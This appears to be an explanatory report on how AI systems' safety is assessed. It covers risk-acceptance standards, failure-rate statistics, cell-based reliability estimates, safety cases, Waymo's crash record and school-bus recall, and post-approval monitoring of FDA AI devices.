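- *At least as good as a competent human*, or as whatever the system replaces. French law requires this of new railway technology, and the FDA asks makers of many new medical devices to show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market.
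- *As low as reasonably practicable*, a principle from British law. The developer must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.
- *No group made worse off.* The system must not raise the risk for any group of people, even if it lowers the average.

The choice between them is partly technical, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call it a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in trains or aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people have judged being killed by an autonomous vehicle 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver.

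The standards can conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to replace its typists with a speech recogniser. The typists make 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 notes, regardless of which doctor dictates. The recogniser makes 4 for 90% of doctors and 24 for the other 10%, whose accents it handles badly, so its average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6. The hospital could add a check that holds unusual doses, which would catch half of the dangerous errors, whether the typists or the recogniser made them. It could also keep typists for the doctors whose accents the recogniser handles badly.

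| | Recogniser alone | Recogniser and dose check | Dose check, and typists for badly served doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per 100,000 notes | 6 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Errors for badly served doctors | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| Fixed limit of 5 on average | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Better than today's typists | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails if the check is cheap | Depends on what typists cost | Passes unless another cheap measure exists |
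| No group worse off | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Whether a system is "better than a human" depends on which human it is compared with and what help that human gets. The recogniser alone makes fewer errors than the hospital's typists, so a hospital that only wants to beat them can install it without the dose check. But typists with the same dose check would make 5 errors, fewer than the recogniser alone. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober adult who pays attention.

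Keeping some typists prevents another 0.7 errors per 100,000 notes, which the hospital's accountant may think is too few to justify the salaries. But without the typists, the error rate rises from 10 to 12 per 100,000 notes for patients whose doctors have accents the software transcribes poorly, and those patients may think the typists are worth keeping.

Applied strictly, the rule that no group may lose would forbid the recogniser with the dose check, which prevents 7 errors per 100,000 notes overall but adds 2 per 100,000 for a tenth of the patients. If the groups are small enough, almost any change makes one of them worse off. The rule is more useful as a reason to look for an option like the one in the third column than as a veto.

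### What failure-free hours can show

The most direct way to find out whether a system meets a fixed limit is to run it and count the failures. If it fails at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made this record less than 5 percent likely. The borderline is where

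e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand hours without a failure show only that a system fails less than about once in 3,300 hours. To show less than one failure per million hours, the limit that Oboril and colleagues used for severe collisions, a developer needs 3 million failure-free hours. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total. For critical aircraft systems, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the same calculation, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop.

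A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs 4.7 million hours in total. A system that is good enough will often fail the test. If it fails on average once in 2 million hours, half the rate the limit allows, it has only a 22 percent chance (e^−1.5) of running for 3 million hours without a failure. A system has to be far better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10 million hours has a 74 percent chance.

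The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, and updates their software every month. Each version drives about 300,000 hours. Even if no car fails, the company can conclude only that each version fails less than once in 100,000 hours. It can add up the hours of several versions, but then it needs reason to believe that the updates made nothing worse. This is hard to establish with machine learning, since retraining a model on pictures of construction zones can change how it labels everything else.

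A change in use weakens the evidence in the same way. Three million hours of driving in Phoenix are weak evidence that a self-driving car can handle snow, and a speech recogniser's record in a quiet clinic is weak evidence that it will work on a ward with a loud fan.

Some engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a mechanical part can fail at random, whereas software fails because of a design flaw and will fail again under the same conditions. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software's safety as if its failures were random, and adds that doing so would not help find the flaw.

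Khlaaf is right that a failure rate doesn't reveal the cause of the failures. But the rate can still be meaningful, because the situations that trigger a flaw come up more or less at random. A car that always misreads a certain kind of trailer will fail as often as it meets one. The rate therefore depends on both the software and its surroundings. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which an AI system will operate before assessing its risks, as makers of automated cars do with the operational design domain. Anyone quoting a failure rate needs such a definition too.

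### Adding up small cells

Random testing spends most of its effort on ordinary inputs that the model handles easily. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, propose a method that makes more use of robustness tests. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often an input from each cell comes up in actual use. These probabilities form the *operational profile*.
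3. Test many inputs in each cell to estimate the chance that the model gets one wrong.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

In symbols,

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the chance of an error there, and λ is the chance that the model gets the next input wrong. Testers compare each output with the correct answer, not just with the outputs for neighbouring inputs, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell gets no credit for being consistent.

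Three large cells show how the sum works, though real cells would be tiny. Suppose a doctor says "eight units" in one of three situations.

| Situation | Share of use | Chance of an error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Fan running | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Fan running and alarm sounding | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

The recogniser gets about one dose in 1,300 wrong. The alarm sounds during only 1 percent of dictations, but those dictations account for 65 percent of the errors. A plain average of the three error rates would be 0.0174, about 23 times too high, because it treats the alarm as if it sounded a third of the time. In an intensive care unit where the alarm sounds during 10 percent of dictations and the room is quiet during 81 percent, the same recogniser's overall error rate is 0.0053, almost seven times the original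 rate of one in 1,300.

The method's most obvious weakness is the number of cells it needs. Zhao and colleagues' main example uses a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is just two numbers between 0 and 1, but they still needed 62,500 cells (250 × 250). A third number would have raised this to over 15 million, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. For pictures, they therefore used a second model to compress each one into 8 or 16 numbers, and tested only the most common cells. One set of small photographs took 6.74 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for 23,000 cells.

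Leaving out the rare cells is risky, since in the hospital example the rarest one causes most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a cautious tester could count every input in the untested cells as an error. But if the tested cells cover 99 percent of use, the estimated error rate can never fall below 1 percent, which might be acceptable for subtitles but not for insulin dosing.

The tester also has to know the correct answer in each cell. Many cells contain no example that a person has labelled, and for these Zhao and colleagues take a majority vote among the model's own outputs. This assumes that the model is right about most of each such cell, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the model is wrong about most of a cell, its errors count as correct answers.

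It may have distorted their own results. In the Siemens example, the estimated error rate was 0.49 percent, but the model got 1.8 percent of ordinary test examples wrong. If those examples resembled actual use, as the method assumes, the two figures should be close. Zhao and colleagues also give 0.49 percent as the upper limit, which matches their formula only if the column labelled as the variance contains the standard deviation. If the column does contain the variance, the limit should be about 0.88 percent, still only half the measured error rate.

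The operational profile can also be wrong. Developers usually collect training data so that every category has plenty of examples, which is sensible for training but makes the data a poor guide to how often each category occurs in real use. They need only unlabeled recordings from real use to estimate the profile.

The method is attractive mainly because it combines accuracy and robustness in one figure. In the later study, Dong and colleagues applied an extended version to a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's model on deliberately disturbed pictures made it more robust but cut its average precision, a common score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. A test of robustness alone would have missed this drop. The researchers warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall.

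### From test results to a claim about one use

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A low error rate alone doesn't establish that a system is safe in a particular hospital, for example. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, health care and tall buildings.

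A common format consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that, in one hospital, the speech recogniser leads to at most one wrong insulin injection per million notes. The numbers are invented, and are the same ones used earlier to calculate the recogniser's permitted error rate.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt to settle |
|---|---|---|
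| At most 1 note in 50 contains an insulin dose | A year of records | Will doctors dictate more doses once dictation is easier? |
| The recogniser gets at most 1 in 2,000 of these doses wrong | 6,000 doses transcribed without an error | Do the recordings include the loudest ward? |
| Staff overlook at most 1 wrong dose in 10 | 200 planted errors, of which staff overlooked 12 | Did the staff know about the test? |
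| The hospital uses the version that it tested | A contract that fixes the version | Does the supplier update the software remotely? |

The argument is that 1/50 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 equals one in a million. This also partly avoids the statistical limit, because showing the result directly would take 3 million notes without a wrong injection, while testing the parts takes a few thousand recordings and 200 planted errors. However, the hospital has to assume that its staff are just as careful where the recogniser makes most of its errors. It can also be less confident in the whole than in the parts. With 95 percent confidence in each of the two test results, the chance that at least one of them misleads could be as high as 10 percent.

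The doubts in the last column matter as much as the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters" and recommend writing them into the safety case, whose authors must then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in making a safety case. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic document that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

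Even perfect test results can support the wrong claim, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that accidents in modern aircraft likewise come from mistakes about what the system had to cope with, not from software that failed to meet its specification. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

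AI adds further difficulties, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several that undermine the traditional approach.

A model may change without its user's knowledge. If a hospital builds a note-writing tool on another company's language model, the company may replace the model, and the hospital's safety case will no longer describe the software in use. The hospital can insist on a fixed version, or save its 6,000 test recordings and run them again after every update. Rerunning them takes little effort, but they lose some of their value if the supplier gets hold of them and tunes the model until it passes.

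Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes only after people have started using it. This is a particular problem for a safety case that rests on what a model can't do. If a developer argues that a customer-service agent is harmless because it can't write working attack code, one user who gets it to do so refutes the argument. A claim that the agent has no access to the company's servers is easier to defend, because it depends less on the agent's abilities.

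It is often unclear what an AI system should be compared with. Developers commonly argue that their system is no worse than what it replaces, but nobody may have measured how well the old system performed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues use the case study of an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. An agency must first find out how often its officials choose the wrong bid before it can show that such a system is no worse, and experts may disagree about which bid was right.

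Critics from traditional safety engineering think many AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for the most capable models concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." The criticism is reasonable but harder to act on for AI. An aircraft engineer knows which design decision keeps a wing attached, while AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular decision.

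Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box tests of a model give very little confidence in it, so they recommend adding a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the model's outputs and that engineers can understand completely. The hospital's dose check is a guard. An engineer can read its few rules in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a speech recogniser. But a guard helps only where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and no simple rule can detect whether a car has overlooked a pedestrian.

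### Waymo's average and its school buses

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, enough to test aggregate evidence. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares their rate with that of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Of the reductions mentioned earlier, the 82 percent drop in crashes with injuries amounts to 841 fewer crashes by Waymo's count, and the 95 percent drop in crashes with serious or fatal injuries amounts to 55 fewer.

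If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about 3. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The estimate for all injury crashes is more precise because there were more of them, roughly 185 against an expected 1,025. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

Waymo's driving record is still short for judging how often its cars cause deaths. If human drivers on these streets cause one death per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without causing any to show that they cause fewer. If people really do want automated cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers in terms of deaths, showing that would take 30 billion miles without a death.

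Waymo made this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, their rate was higher. Austin still accounts for only 21 million of Waymo's miles, so the overall figure would hardly change if the cars did badly there.

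The comparison has other limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result may not apply to rural roads. The 270 million miles also come from many versions of the software, and the latest version may be better or worse than the average. The comparison also uses the average driver as its benchmark rather than a careful one.

Averages can hide a lot even when a company breaks them down by type of crash. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo separated 11 types of crash and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But pedestrians are a much broader category than children getting off a school bus.

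Waymo has been trying for a year to stop its cars from driving past school buses that have their red lights flashing or stop arm out. The cars would slow down or stop for the bus, then drive on too early. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the company, all of them had received the corrected software by mid-November.

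According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to find out whether that recall had solved the problem, since most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix. At least one of them involved human error as well as a software failure, because the car in Austin drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

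Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. More incidents after the fix could mean that it failed, or that Waymo had more cars on the road and schools were watching them more closely. A lack of citations could mean that the cars now stop, or that nobody caught the ones that didn't. Schools were also closed for part of the time between March and November.

Waymo would have more convincing evidence if its cars had met 30,000 stopped school buses since the last change to the relevant software and waited every time. By the 3/n rule, this would show that they pass fewer than 1 in 10,000. Waymo could presumably count these encounters from its cars' recordings. A fair judgement would also need the rate for human drivers, who pass stopped school buses too. Three did so in Austin just before the Waymo car did.

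The school-bus problem barely affects Waymo's average, so the average can't be used to detect it. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics. Even if one of the cars had seriously injured a child, the number of serious crashes would have gone from about 3 to 4, and the reduction from 95 to 93 percent. As with road works, the cars can have a good overall record and still handle one situation badly. A city council can reasonably rely on the average when deciding whether to allow the cars, but a school in Austin can learn very little from it about how they behave near its buses.

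### Medical devices after approval

In medicine, by contrast, there is often no record of outcomes to average. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and published research for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. He could link only 34 of them, or 2.5 percent, to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital.

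This doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices are dangerous, or even untested. A maker can check software on stored scans without registering a trial, and the search could have missed trials that don't name the device. But tests on stored scans measure only the model's accuracy, and whether patients do better also depends on what doctors do with its output.

Outcome trials are also difficult. If a device reduced the share of patients who die from 2 to 1.8 percent, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be a waste of money for software that only sorts scans into a convenient order, but its absence is harder to excuse for a device that helps decide who gets emergency treatment.

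Lunde partly blames the rule that lets makers win clearance by comparing a new device with an older one. The comparison is only as good as the evidence for the older device. If each generation makes 5 percent more errors than the last, most tests will miss the difference, but the tenth successor will make 63 percent more errors than the original.

Because so little evidence is available before approval, hospitals have to gather more afterwards. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable and named no hospitals, so for now this is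 a plan. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

Measuring performance across hospitals would count the uses in which nothing went wrong, which reports alone leave out, as the dispute over the TruDi navigation system showed. Pooling the data can also reveal a rise in errors sooner. Suppose a recogniser gets 1 insulin dose in 2,000 wrong, and an update doubles that rate. A hospital that checks 200 doses a month would go from about one error in ten months to one in five, and might not notice for years. Across fifty such hospitals, errors would rise from about 5 a month to 10. At the old rate, only about 3 percent of months would have 10 or more errors, so somebody would have good reason to investigate within weeks.

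But the pooled figure would hide a failure that affects only one hospital, such as the one with the loudest ward, so each hospital still has to monitor its own results and decide in advance how to respond to them. Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device out of use. If a clinician is supposed to check the AI's reading of an X-ray, he argued, the hospital has to find out how often such checks catch a serious error. It also needs someone with the authority to switch the device off for a whole department, and someone to decide when it is safe to switch it back on.
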